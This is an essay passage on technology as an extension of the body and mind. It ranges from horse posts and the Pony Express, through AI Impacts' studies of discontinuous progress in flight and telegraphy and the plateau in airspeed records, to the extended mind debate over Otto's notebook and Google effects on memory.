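The Pony Express shows how much the horse itself could speed up a message. From April 1860, its riders carried mail 1,966 miles between Missouri and California in about 10 days, according to the National Park Service. The first westbound trip took 9 days and 23 hours and the first eastbound trip 11 days and 12 hours, according to an account that UCSB Geography reproduces. Mail had previously taken more than three weeks to cross the country (USPS, 2024), so the service more than halved the time without using a faster kind of animal.

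The comparison below covers this relay and three other ways of travelling the same distance. The daily distances for a lone runner and a lone horse are rough assumptions about what each could sustain for weeks. The figure for a relay of runners comes from the Inca empire, which had no horses. According to Spanish chroniclers, its messengers could carry a message about 150 miles in a day.

| Method | Miles a day | Days for 1,966 miles |
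|---|---|---|
| One runner | 30 | 66 |
| One horse and rider | 40 | 49 |
| Relay of runners | 150 | 13 |
| Relay of fresh horses | 197 | 10 |

Giving the lone runner a horse saves 17 days, while replacing him with a relay of runners saves 53. These results do not depend much on the assumptions. Even if a lone horse could manage 60 miles every day, it would still need 33 days, more than twice as long as the relay of runners. Most of the gain comes from never stopping to rest.

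A relay with horses needed far fewer people than one on foot. Inca messengers ran only a mile or two each, so a route as long as the Pony Express's would have needed at least a thousand of them. The Pony Express started with 80 riders, 200 men to manage the stations and up to 500 horses. Riders changed horses every 10 to 15 miles, so each letter used between about 130 and 200 horses. People still had to place the stations, stock them with feed and have the next horse ready. Horse Canada describes a modern 131-mile coach run from Bristol to London that needed five teams of horses and 35 helpers for one driver.

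Xenophon's *Cyropaedia* describes how Cyrus, the founder of the Persian empire, tested how far a horse could be ridden hard in a day without breaking down. He then built stations at that distance, with grooms, fresh horses and an official to receive and forward letters. Night riders sometimes took over from day riders. Much of the *Cyropaedia* is fiction, so the story of the test may be too, but Xenophon wrote while the Persian post was still running. The Diplomat's *Pandemics and the Post* (2020) counts more than 100 stations between Susa, in what is now Iran, and Sardis, near the Aegean coast. Under ideal conditions a message could make the journey in about nine days, a tenth of the usual time on foot, according to TheCollector's *How Cyrus the Great Built the First Empire-Wide Postal System*.

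At its best, the Persian post covered the roughly 1,600 miles between Susa and Sardis at nearly 180 miles a day. Well over two thousand years later, the Pony Express managed about 197. Horse posts had grown far more extensive in the meantime, and the Mongol network of the thirteenth century covered roughly 60,000 kilometres, but the top speed of a message on land had hardly increased. In October 1861, engineers completed a telegraph line across the United States that could carry a message in minutes, which put the Pony Express out of business after eighteen months of service.

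This is a very large jump in level, and it followed more than two thousand years of almost no change. A forecaster who had relied on the record of the horse posts would have missed it. Technologies that extend the body can go through long plateaus as well as steady growth, and we can't tell from either when the next jump will come.

### An extension with a will of its own

Kapp's theory that tools copy organs explains little about the horse, since breeders altered the horse but did not invent it or model its legs on ours. McLuhan's theory fits better, because a horse does the work of human feet. Brey counts trained animals as extensions, and describes training as the use of rewards and punishments to impose human will on an animal.

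Brey also describes tools that their users stop noticing, such as a blind man's cane, which drops out of his awareness as he attends to the kerb at its tip. A good rider may feel the ground through a horse in much the same way, until the horse, which is also watching the road, shies at something the rider has not seen. Granger makes a similar point about an ancient Chinese postal station, from which more than 20,000 administrative texts survive. She argues that although the post looks mechanical on a map, it depended on the compliance of individual horses, which could disrupt the work as well as perform it.

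A horse is a better comparison for an autonomous machine than a hammer is, because a horse notices hazards, fills in details that the rider never specified, and sometimes refuses. An AI agent, a system that chooses its own actions as it carries out a task over many steps, does at least the first two. The owner of either one has to train it, learn what it is likely to do, and decide how far to trust it.

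The car, by contrast, was a step back towards the hammer, because people took over the steering that the horse used to share. A tired horse may find its own way home, while an ordinary car runs off the road if its driver falls asleep. *Faster Than Life* imagines self-driving cars that owners could leave anywhere and that would park themselves or drive home, much as a horse might find its way back. So transport has not moved steadily from human control towards machine control.

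The comparison with AI is also seriously limited, because a horse is stronger and faster than its rider but understands far less about where they are going and why. People could fence horses in, breed them for docility over many generations and predict what would frighten them. This success is good evidence that people can control something stronger than themselves, but much weaker evidence that they could control something cleverer. Vinge was worried about the second case when he said humans were not the tools of rabbits.

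### How engines replaced the horse

The first engines on rails increased the demand for horses. Before 1830, according to *Faster Than Life*, 36 stagecoaches ran daily between Liverpool and Manchester. A railway then opened between the two cities and carried passengers at 17 miles an hour, more smoothly and cheaply than a coach. Within a few years the stagecoaches and the inns that served them had gone, and many people predicted the end of the horse.

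But laying rails to every door was too expensive, so horses carried passengers and goods to and from the stations. As cities grew, operators introduced horse-drawn omnibuses, which were already carrying over 41 million passengers a year in London alone in the 1860s. London's horses dropped about 1,000 tons of dung on the streets each week in 1851, and about that much each day a generation later. Demand for horses in British cities did not peak until 1901, about seventy years after the arrival of the railway, which had been expected to make them redundant.

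Motor vehicles replaced working horses because they could also make short trips. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. In the United States, the number of horses and mules on farms peaked at about 26 million in the late 1910s and had fallen to about 3 million by 1960. Clark points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

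*Faster Than Life* offers a reason why the change came so quickly after millennia of slow improvement. People added the saddle, the stirrup and the horse collar, but they could never make a horse gallop twice as fast on half the hay. When engines arrived, anyone could tinker with their workings. If this is right, the pace of improvement changed sharply with the move from muscle to engines because engines were much easier to improve. Software is even easier to alter and copy, though that alone does not show that making it more capable will stay easy.

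### Leontief's comparison

In 1983 the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief said he expected people to lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming. Economists often say that displaced workers can find other jobs if wages adjust, but as Clark's remark about feed shows, nothing guarantees that the new wage will be enough to live on.

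Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee replied in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that people, unlike horses, can own property and so receive income from machines. People can also vote for policies that share out the gains or protect jobs. They also want the company of other people, so some work will keep its value because a human does it.

These are good reasons to think that people need not share the horse's fate, but they would protect people in different ways. Owning shares in a machine gives a person an income but nothing to do, and it helps only shareholders. Voters can redistribute money if governments remain answerable to them after no longer needing their labour. Only the demand for human company directly preserves jobs for people, and nobody knows how many jobs it could support.

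Other economists reply that technology keeps creating new tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), argue that people, unlike horses, have an advantage over machines in new and more complex tasks. The record since the Second World War supports them. David Autor and colleagues, in *New Frontiers* (2024), estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940.

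Yet horses got new tasks too. In the nineteenth century they began pulling omnibuses and delivering parcels from railway stations, and for seventy years this work made them more valuable. It disappeared once machines could do it more cheaply. The argument from new tasks has held up so well for people because they learn new tasks far more readily than horses. It would fail if machines learned each new task as soon as people did, and at lower cost. Strong demand for human workers today doesn't rule this out, because demand for horses was also strong in 1900.

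Human transport kept improving throughout this period, while horses ceased to be part of it. A graph of the speed or cost of travel would show the improvement but not what happened to the horses. The argument from tools takes the traveller's point of view, in which the horse, the train and the car each extended people who still chose where to go. Leontief feared that people would end up in the horse's position. A graph of economic output could look much the same in either case, so even a perfectly smooth one would not show which position we were in.

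## The aeroplane and the measurement of sudden progress

The argument from tools depends on progress being smooth, though a smooth graph may not show who will be replaced as horses were. Noë lists tools in order without asking how much each one added, or how quickly. The research group AI Impacts has tried to answer those questions for dozens of past technologies, to help judge whether AI is likely to improve in sudden leaps. Several of its cases involve flight, and progress looks smooth in some and abrupt in others.

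### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to reach the new record. The researchers choose something to measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and find the record at each date. They then estimate how fast the record had been rising and compare each new record with the one expected from that trend.

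Suppose the distance record for a paper aeroplane rises by 1 metre a year, and then someone beats last year's record by 31 metres. The trend predicted 1 of those metres, so the throw is 30 metres ahead of it, a break of 30 years. If the record had been rising by only 10 centimetres a year, the same throw would have been a break of 309 years. A jump can therefore measure as a long break because it is large or because earlier progress was slow.

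The researchers also subtract the time since the last record. If a record stands for 30 years and someone then adds 30 metres, there is no break, because the record has only returned to its trend. For records that grow exponentially, meaning by a constant percentage each year, they count percentage growth instead of metres. If a record usually doubles every ten years, a sudden eightfold increase is three doublings, or 30 years of progress at once.

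AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a break large if it puts a technology at least 100 years ahead of the earlier trend, and robust if that trend was clear enough for the new record to be a real departure from it. Researchers have to judge how clear the trend was, where it starts and what shape it has, and these decisions can change the answer enormously. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The investigation puts it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that steepens until it becomes infinite.

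### Airspeed and ocean crossings

The Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first recognised airspeed record in 1906, at 25.6 miles an hour, according to Code One's *Absolute Blackbirds*. By 1976 the record was more than 85 times higher. Yet AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* reports only one jump of more than ten years ahead of trend in that period. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British experimental jet, put the record 19 years ahead.

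The growth rate changed far more. The record had been rising by an average of 16 mph a year, but in the ten years from just before the Fairey Delta 2's flight to 1965, it rose by an average of 129 mph a year.

Progress in the speed of Atlantic crossings looks much less smooth. AI Impacts found seven sudden jumps in the speed of the fastest passenger trip, each equal to more than about ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

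| Fastest crossing | Year | Break in years | Speed in knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus's second voyage | 1493 | 1,465 | 5.8 |
| The steamship *Oregon* | 1884 | 10 | 18.6 |
| Alcock and Brown's non-stop flight | 1919 | 351 | 106 |
| Focke-Wulf Condor airliner | 1938 | 19 | 174 |
| Lockheed Constellation airliner | 1945 | 25 | 288 |
| Concorde | 1973 | 19 | 1,035 |
| SR-71 Blackbird | 1974 | 21 | 1,569 |

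The largest break in the table, Columbus's second crossing, is the least informative about technology, because he probably crossed faster thanks to a crew that had experience and knew where they were going. The 1919 figure is more informative. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Their gain of about 80 knots was far smaller than Concorde's later one, but liners had been improving so slowly that it amounted to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

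Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how steady improvement in aeroplanes could produce such a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and the crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Engineers spent sixteen years improving both range and speed, but none of the extra speed counted towards the ocean record until the range was sufficient, when all of it counted at once.

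### The telegraph cable

Message speed shows even larger jumps. When ships carried the mail, a letter could cross the Atlantic no faster than a passenger. In 1858 engineers completed a telegraph cable along the ocean floor. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts this cable 2,085 years ahead of the trend for a 140-character message. A second cable, in 1866, was a further jump of 1,335 years. That figure is so large partly because the researchers don't treat a single jump as the start of a new trend.

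The first cable worked badly. Queen Victoria's greeting of 98 words to President James Buchanan took 16 hours to send, and his reply of 149 words took 10, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). The signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. One engineer raised the voltage, which destroyed the insulation after 400 messages.

Sixteen hours was still a great improvement on the twelve days that CFR Education (2017) gives for a message by ship and land. But Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. At the quicker pace of Buchanan's reply, the threshold would have been more than 3,000 words. The cable was therefore very useful to a merchant who wanted the price of cotton, but not to a publisher who wanted the text of a novel.

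The break disappears on another measure, the bandwidth-distance product, which engineers often use to rate communication lines. It is the amount of information a line can carry each second multiplied by the distance the line can carry it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) reports no break of more than ten years in this product between 1840 and 2015. The researchers warn that the page contains uncorrected errors but doubt that these affect the conclusion.

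### What the measure leaves out

A defender of the argument from tools can therefore accurately cite airspeed or bandwidth, and an opponent can just as accurately cite the speed of a crossing or of a short telegram. The appropriate measure depends on what someone needs to know. In 1903 a shipping company would have wanted to know when aeroplanes could compete for its passengers, and it could not have worked that out from a graph of airspeed alone.

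AI could cross a similar threshold. A system might get steadily better at an accountant's tasks for years without replacing any accountants, because somebody still has to check its work. If it then became reliable enough to work unchecked, many accountants could quickly lose their jobs. Its test scores would reflect real, steady improvement but would be a poor guide to its effect on employment.

Speed also fails to capture the most obvious thing about flight, which is that people cannot fly at all without a machine. Santos-Dumont's 25.6 mph was about the pace of a galloping horse and well below that of an express train, so his machine would have seemed a step backwards if judged by speed alone. But the aeroplane, which Brey used as a counterexample to Kapp, gives people an ability that their bodies lack.

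AI Impacts' method cannot measure how large a jump the first appearance of an ability was, because it needs at least two earlier records to establish a trend and a new ability has none. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a broader measure that also applies to older technologies, such as altitude. A balloon had reached 4,000 metres in 1784, long before the aeroplane, in a jump equal to 1,032 years of progress at the previous rate. But altitude doesn't distinguish a balloonist, who drifts with the wind, from a pilot, who can choose a destination.

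### How common large breaks are

The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one break of more than ten years, and 15 had a break of more than a hundred. Only 12 trends, or 32 per cent, had a break that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of these breaks, including the two telegraph cables, the 1919 flight, the *Great Eastern* and nuclear weapons. On average, large, robust breaks accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress.

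These figures probably overstate how often technology jumps, since the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They describe the results as a loose upper limit. But Grace writes that large breaks were more common than she had thought. Her average of one large, robust break per trend every thousand years also understates how common they have been in modern times, because some of the trends cover thousands of years with very poor data, and most of the breaks the team found came after 1800.

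The record gives some support to people who expect no sudden jump from AI. Most progress came in smaller steps, even in trends chosen for their jumps. The two AI trends in the collection, image recognition and chess, had no jump of more than ten years' progress, although two trends are too few to settle much.

The record is less reassuring about sharp changes in the rate of progress. Such changes occurred at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one coincided with a jump. Grace suggests that people who see a jump should expect further fast progress, but she describes this as a quick observation that someone ought to check. If it holds, even a small jump in some measure of AI would be a reason to doubt that the old trend will continue.

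### Half a century without a faster jet

On 28 July 1976, the American pilot Eldon Joersz flew a Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird spy plane at 3,529.56 kilometres an hour (about 2,194 mph) over a straight 25-kilometre course at 80,600 feet. His speed record still stood forty years later, according to FAI's *40 Years Ago Today* (2016), a press release from the world governing body for air sports. FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, its entry for the flight, now lists the record as retired because the rules changed, not because somebody flew faster. The record is for aircraft that take off under their own power. Rocket planes launched from bombers have flown faster, and so have astronauts.

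Extrapolating from the middle of the century would have failed badly. The record rose by 129 mph a year in the decade to 1965. At that rate, it would have gained almost 7,900 mph more by 2026, over three times the speed Joersz reached. Even at the older rate of 16 mph a year, it would have gained 800 mph between 1976 and 2026, but it did not rise at all.

The SR-71 last flew in 1999. Newdick and Rogoway (2026) report in *Did NASA's Administrator Just Tease An SR-71 Blackbird Follow-On X-Plane?* that NASA is now trying to get "back in the business of flying high and fast again". Moise (2026) reports in *NASA readuce în atenție legendarul SR-71, cel mai rapid avion din lume* that NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said in September 2026 that the agency would soon fly as high and as fast as it had decades ago, and then faster. NASA has moved an old SR-71 from its display site in California, and a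 former Blackbird test engineer says that people are working on it. SlashGear's *NASA Chief Teases The Return Of The World's Fastest Spy Plane* notes that NASA has not explained what the aircraft is for.

Airline passengers can no longer fly as fast as they could before British Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003. No supersonic airliner has replaced it. Concorde's record transatlantic crossing averaged 1,035 knots, or about 1,900 km/h, whereas AirlineGeeks' *The Jetstream and Transatlantic Speed Records* (2023) gives 800 to 900 km/h as the normal speed of a passenger aircraft. AVweb's *Near-Historic Jet Streams Lead To Record Groundspeeds For Airliners* describes a flight from Newark to Lisbon that reached a groundspeed of 838 mph, but the extra speed came from a very strong tailwind, and the aircraft was moving no faster than usual through the air.

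### Why growth levels off

Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first, speeds up as engineers learn what works, and slows again as the technology approaches some limit. In the simplest mathematical version, the logistic curve, the growth in a year depends on both the level reached so far and the room left below the limit:

growth = r × level × (1 − level/limit)

Here r is the growth rate when the limit is still far away. With a limit of 100 units and an r of 50 per cent a year, growth is about half a unit a year at a level of 1 unit. It reaches its maximum of 12.5 units a year at 50 units, then falls to 4.5 at 90 units and about half a unit again at 99.

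This makes the limit hard to see in advance. At 10 units the level is still growing by 45 per cent a year, compared with a steady 50 per cent for an exponential curve with no limit. With real, untidy data, a forecaster could hardly tell the two curves apart. Most growth eventually levels off, but a forecaster can't infer from this whether AI is near the bottom or the top of its curve.

Heat is one of the limits on fast flight. At three times the speed of sound, compression and friction heated the SR-71's leading edges to more than 260°C, and the metal near its engines to as much as 560°C. Ordinary aluminium alloys soften permanently above 150°C, so the designers made 93 per cent of the airframe from titanium, which was expensive and hard to work. These figures come from Centrum.cz's *Nejslavnější americký špionážní letoun by bez pomoci Moskvy nikdy nevzlétl*, a popular article. The body grew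 by 5 to 10 centimetres in flight, so the designers left gaps between the panels. The aircraft therefore leaked fuel on the runway and had to refuel in the air soon after take-off. Lockheed built only 32 of them.

These problems made each increase in speed more expensive than the last, though higher speeds were still possible. Each increase was also worth less to passengers. If a flight takes seven hours, doubling the speed saves three and a half hours. Doubling it again saves an hour and three quarters, and the journey to the airport takes as long as before. More speed can therefore stop being worthwhile for an airline well before engineers reach the limit of what is possible. Concorde also burned far more fuel per passenger than slower jets, and its sonic boom largely confined supersonic flight to the ocean.

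Records also depend on how much people want to break them. Shipping lines competed for an unofficial prize for the fastest regular crossing, but after planes took over, people seem to have cared less about the record. AI Impacts points out that an aircraft from 1965 set the 1979 record for a subsonic airliner, so somebody could probably have set it years earlier. The captain's description suggests he made the attempt on little more than a whim.

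### Nordmann's grandmother

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) argues that progress more generally has slowed. He compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, watched men walk on the moon, "with little to come of it", and credits his own lifetime mainly with information technology and the contraceptive pill.

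A singularity would have to change human life, not just machines, so Nordmann is right to ask how much difference inventions made to people. But his comparison depends on which inventions he lists. One reader replied with a long list of later inventions, including mobile phones, medical scanners and satellite navigation. Writing in 2008, Nordmann was also comparing a completed life with one that had only reached its early fifties.

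His figure for child mortality is firmer evidence, but it would level off even if medicine kept improving at the same rate. If 20 in every 100 children die young, cutting deaths by 80 per cent saves 16 of them. A second cut of 80 per cent can save only about 3 of the remaining 4. The second cut might need as large a medical advance as the first, but far fewer families would notice it.

Nordmann's comparison damages Kurzweil's claim that change is accelerating across the board, but it gives Noë's argument little support. If one generation saw far more change than the next, then extension does not proceed at a steady pace, and another generation could see a burst as large as the one Nordmann's grandmother saw.

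He also criticises people who extend growth curves into the future without asking what might stop the growth. Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, held partly because chip manufacturers adopted it as a target and spent heavily to meet it. Its success is no reason to expect the same growth in medicine or brain science.

Nordmann's example is the brain implant. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute with their brains, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that the method would match speech by 2020. Nordmann thought they had ignored the great concentration that each bit required. The enthusiasts were wrong about the date. In 2023 the patient of Willett and colleagues managed 62 words a minute, which was less than half the speed of ordinary conversation but roughly sixty times the 2006 rate. The researchers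 used the patient's attempts to speak, which made the older method's limit much less important.

### When a new technology has different limits

The usual reply to evidence of a plateau is that each technology has its own limits. Heat at high speed limits an aeroplane but has no bearing on how well a computer can reason. Another reader of Nordmann's article described this with S-shaped curves, in which one technology often prompts the growth of another as it levels off. Kurzweil claims that people change their basic technical approaches ever more often, which in effect means that successors arrive ever faster.

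Weapons show how a successor technology can cause a sudden but predictable break in the overall record. Planes were the fastest way to send a bomb across the Atlantic until 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which travelled at around 10,000 knots. This cut the minimum time for an attack between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes, a jump equal to roughly 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace argues that an observer could have predicted it by watching rockets as well as planes. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach an enormous speed to cross an ocean. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and the jump was bound to come once they had the range.

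But successors do not always arrive quickly. Before the Egyptians built their first great pyramid, the tallest known structure was about 13 metres high. Within about a century they had built one of 146.5 metres. According to Grace, nobody then built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. A plateau need not last, because other technologies have other limits, but this doesn't show that a particular successor will come soon or that its own limits are far away.

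The missile and the telegraph are also alike in that neither carries people. Before them, the fastest way to get a bomb or a letter across the Atlantic was to send it with people, who had to be kept safe on the way. In 1957 the missile increased the speed of weapons but not of passengers. People still chose the missile's target, but they had to do so before launch, whereas a bomber's crew could turn back at any point on the way.

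## The internet as an outside memory

Writing lets a fact outlast the person who knew it. In the seventh century BCE, a Mesopotamian scribe called Nabû-shuma-iddin wrote a detailed description of an inscribed brick on a small clay drum. The brick, made for a much earlier king, has since gone missing, but Literary Hub's *How Ancient Receipts Ushered in the Dawn of the Written Word* can still describe it because the drum survived.

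If the singularity has already happened, as Noë argues, it could be roughly dated to the arrival of writing. On this version of the argument, the first singularity came in antiquity, when people stopped depending on what one brain could hold. The internet would then serve the same purpose as a clay tablet, with more capacity and speed.

### Five sheep in an envelope

The anthropologist Levinson, in *On Cognitive Artifacts*, divides tools into those that amplify the body, such as hammers, horses and jet planes, and those that help with thinking, such as maps, abacuses and writing. He traces Sumerian writing to bookkeeping. People recorded a debt of, say, five sheep by sealing clay tokens inside a clay envelope and carving marks on the outside as a reminder of what it held. Eventually they stopped using the tokens, because the marks were enough to record the debt.

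A written list helps partly because people can keep only about four items in mind at once. A clay tablet can hold more, and the list stays available while the reader counts the items, reorders them or corrects a mistake. Learning to read also changes the brain. According to Levinson, reading takes over part of a region that would otherwise help recognise faces, and strengthens the connections between the hemispheres.

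Writing is a much better candidate for an early singularity than the stick or the rake. A clerk recording sheep could hardly have foreseen written law, astronomy or the novel, so writing probably brought a break in prediction. But it is a poor precedent for a sudden break, because the step from tokens to marks was small and the larger consequences took many centuries. It did not bring a break in control either, because a clay tablet does nothing until somebody reads it.

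### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that a tablet can be part of a mind, depending on how someone uses it, though most people would say it only stores information for one. Their paper is the main source of the extended mind thesis, which would support Noë's claim about the mind better than his remark that people think with symbols they made.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus 200 to select the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it would fit, which they could have done in their heads. If a future player had a brain implant that turned shapes as quickly as the button does, we would probably count the implant's work as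 part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

They generalise this into the parity principle. If something outside the head does a job that we would readily count as thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the person's thinking.

Their best-known example extends the principle from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook and writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address in it and goes to 53rd Street too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also had the belief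 before he looked it up.

They add a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he walks to the wrong street. If beliefs explain people's actions, the two men have different beliefs, even though they differ only in their notebooks.

The thesis doesn't make everything a person uses part of their mind. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

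1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. A brief loss of access, such as when Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, doesn't matter much, because Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep either.

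### Whether a search engine qualifies

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts" as an outside memory, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That description now fits many people, so the conditions are worth revisiting.

A phone meets the condition of constant access about as well as Otto's notebook does, because many people carry one everywhere. But the notebook's contents stay the same until Otto changes them. A search engine may give someone else a different answer, and its answer may be different next month because the pages and the way it ranks them have changed.

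How easy the internet is to use as a memory depends on the question. A person can find a museum's address in a few seconds, but to find out whether a pain in the knee needs treatment, they have to choose the right search terms, compare several pages and understand them, which is more like research than remembering.

Smart (2021), in *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind*, describes an app that removes some of this effort. Gustav wears a headset that can display text over what he sees. When he looks at a painting in a gallery and taps the air, the headset sends a photograph to an online image-recognition service, checks the resulting keywords against a database drawn from Wikipedia, and displays the title and artist beside the painting. Frida has no headset but knows the same paintings from memory. If both give the same answers, Smart sees little reason to credit only Frida with knowledge.

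But Gustav's headset does more for him than Otto's notebook does for Otto, because Otto once learned the address himself, whereas Gustav may never have heard of the painter. If Gustav knows the answer before he taps the air, he presumably also knows the name of every other painting the service could identify, including those in museums he has never visited.

Trust is the hardest condition to judge. Many people accept the top search result without checking it, so a search engine may meet the condition in practice, though their trust may not be justified. Otto has some reason to trust his notebook because he chose what went into it. Nobody has read and accepted the whole internet, and a person who believed everything they could find there would hold contradictory beliefs, such as that the earth is both round and flat.

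A search engine therefore fails the fourth condition and meets the others only for some questions and some users. A phone's address book or calendar meets the conditions much better, because its owner entered most of the contents, consults it constantly and rarely doubts it. If the extended mind thesis is true, a person's mind may include part of their phone, but it includes very little of the internet.

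### The pencil and the migraine

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa mock the thesis with a riddle that asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answers that it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse defenders of the thesis of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that something is part of a mind from its close interaction with one. A nerve makes a muscle contract, for example, but isn't part of the muscle.

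They also propose a test for what does belong to a mind. Thinking must involve some content whose meaning doesn't depend on people agreeing on it. The word "dog" means a dog only by convention, so the ink in Otto's notebook would mean nothing if there were no English speakers. A thought about a dog doesn't seem to depend on such an agreement.

Clark replied to them in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that the two sides are largely talking past each other. He has a point that nobody claims the pencil thinks by itself, just as nobody claims that a single neuron does. The argument about Otto also depends on the notebook doing the same job as a memory, not just on close contact. Piredda (2017) defends the thesis too, in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, and notes that Adams and Aizawa accept that minds could extend beyond the head and deny only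 that human minds actually do.

Adams and Aizawa's evidence that brains process information differently from consumer electronics is partly out of date. They pointed out that brains could handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while phones and computers could not. Phones now do both, so the gap in ability is no longer evidence of a difference. Adams and Aizawa could still reply that a phone does these things by a different process, or that its symbols have only the meaning people give them.

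A more serious difficulty for the thesis is deciding how similar two jobs must be. Kirchhoff warns in *Extended cognition and constitution* that arguments from parity lead either to "cognitive bloat" or to a stalemate over how finely to describe the job. If the job is just to store information and supply it on request, the notebook qualifies, but so might a public library. If the job also includes fading, distorting and bringing up related memories unprompted, as human memory does, the notebook doesn't qualify. Otto's story doesn't settle which description to use.

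Dror and Harnad (2008), in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*, argue that a mental state is one that somebody feels. Their test case is a migraine. Individual officials can have one, but the American government cannot, even if it describes a problem as a headache. They argue that books and computers extend what people can do without extending their minds. They compare them to a telescope, which sends better input to the eye, and a car, which magnifies a small movement of the foot, neither of which is part of its user's mind.

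This rule is clear, but it also excludes a good deal of what happens inside the head. Dror and Harnad describe someone who can't remember who wrote a line of poetry, goes to bed, and wakes up with the name Longfellow. The person felt nothing while the brain was finding the name. Inga likewise felt nothing about 53rd Street until she needed the address, so if beliefs must be felt, she had no belief about it before then. Dror and Harnad see the difficulty and ask whether the unconscious machinery of thought might include Google after all, but they leave the question to the reader.

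We can judge the argument from tools without deciding whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind. If he loses the notebook, he can't find the museum either way. Counting a machine as part of someone's mind also wouldn't make its effects any less sudden.

### Remembering where to look

Access to the internet might change what people remember, whether or not the internet counts as part of the mind. Couples already divide up the work of remembering. Clark and Chalmers quote a newspaper story about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife, Nell, who seldom forgot them. Psychologists call this transactive memory. Each person remembers some things and, for the rest, remembers only who is likely to know.

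In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner tested whether people treat computers as an outside memory. In one of their four experiments, 60 people typed 40 trivia facts into a computer, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed the computer would save the facts, and half believed it would erase them. When asked to write down as many facts as they could remember, the people who expected the computer to erase the facts recalled about 30 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for the others. Telling people beforehand to memorise the facts made little difference.

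In another experiment, 32 people learned that the computer had saved each fact in one of six folders, with names such as "Facts" and "Data". They later recalled 23 per cent of the facts but named the correct folder 49 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that people remember where to find information better than the information itself. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a person who had forgotten everything could still guess the right folder about one time in six but would be unlikely to guess a fact.

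A third experiment asked people easy or hard trivia questions and then had them name the colours of various words. After hard questions they were slower with words such as "Google", which the researchers took as a sign that they were already thinking about computers. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science between 2010 and 2015* (2018), Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated one experiment from each of 21 papers. They confirmed the original finding in 13 cases, but not in this one. Guido Hesselmann's later attempt, *No Conclusive Evidence that Difficult General Knowledge Questions Cause a "Google Stroop Effect"* (2020), did not confirm it either.

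These failures count against the claim that a hard question automatically makes people think of Google. They don't bear directly on the experiments with saved facts, which have fared somewhat better. In a 2021 paper, Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm found that people remember saved information less well than deleted information, but only if they have reason to think that the saving works. This resembles Clark and Chalmers's condition of trust.

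Saving can also help memory. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), Storm and Sean Stone had people study one file and then another. They remembered more of the second file if they had been able to save the first, presumably because they no longer had to keep it in mind. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable. So some of the forgetting that Sparrow and her colleagues measured may free capacity for something else.

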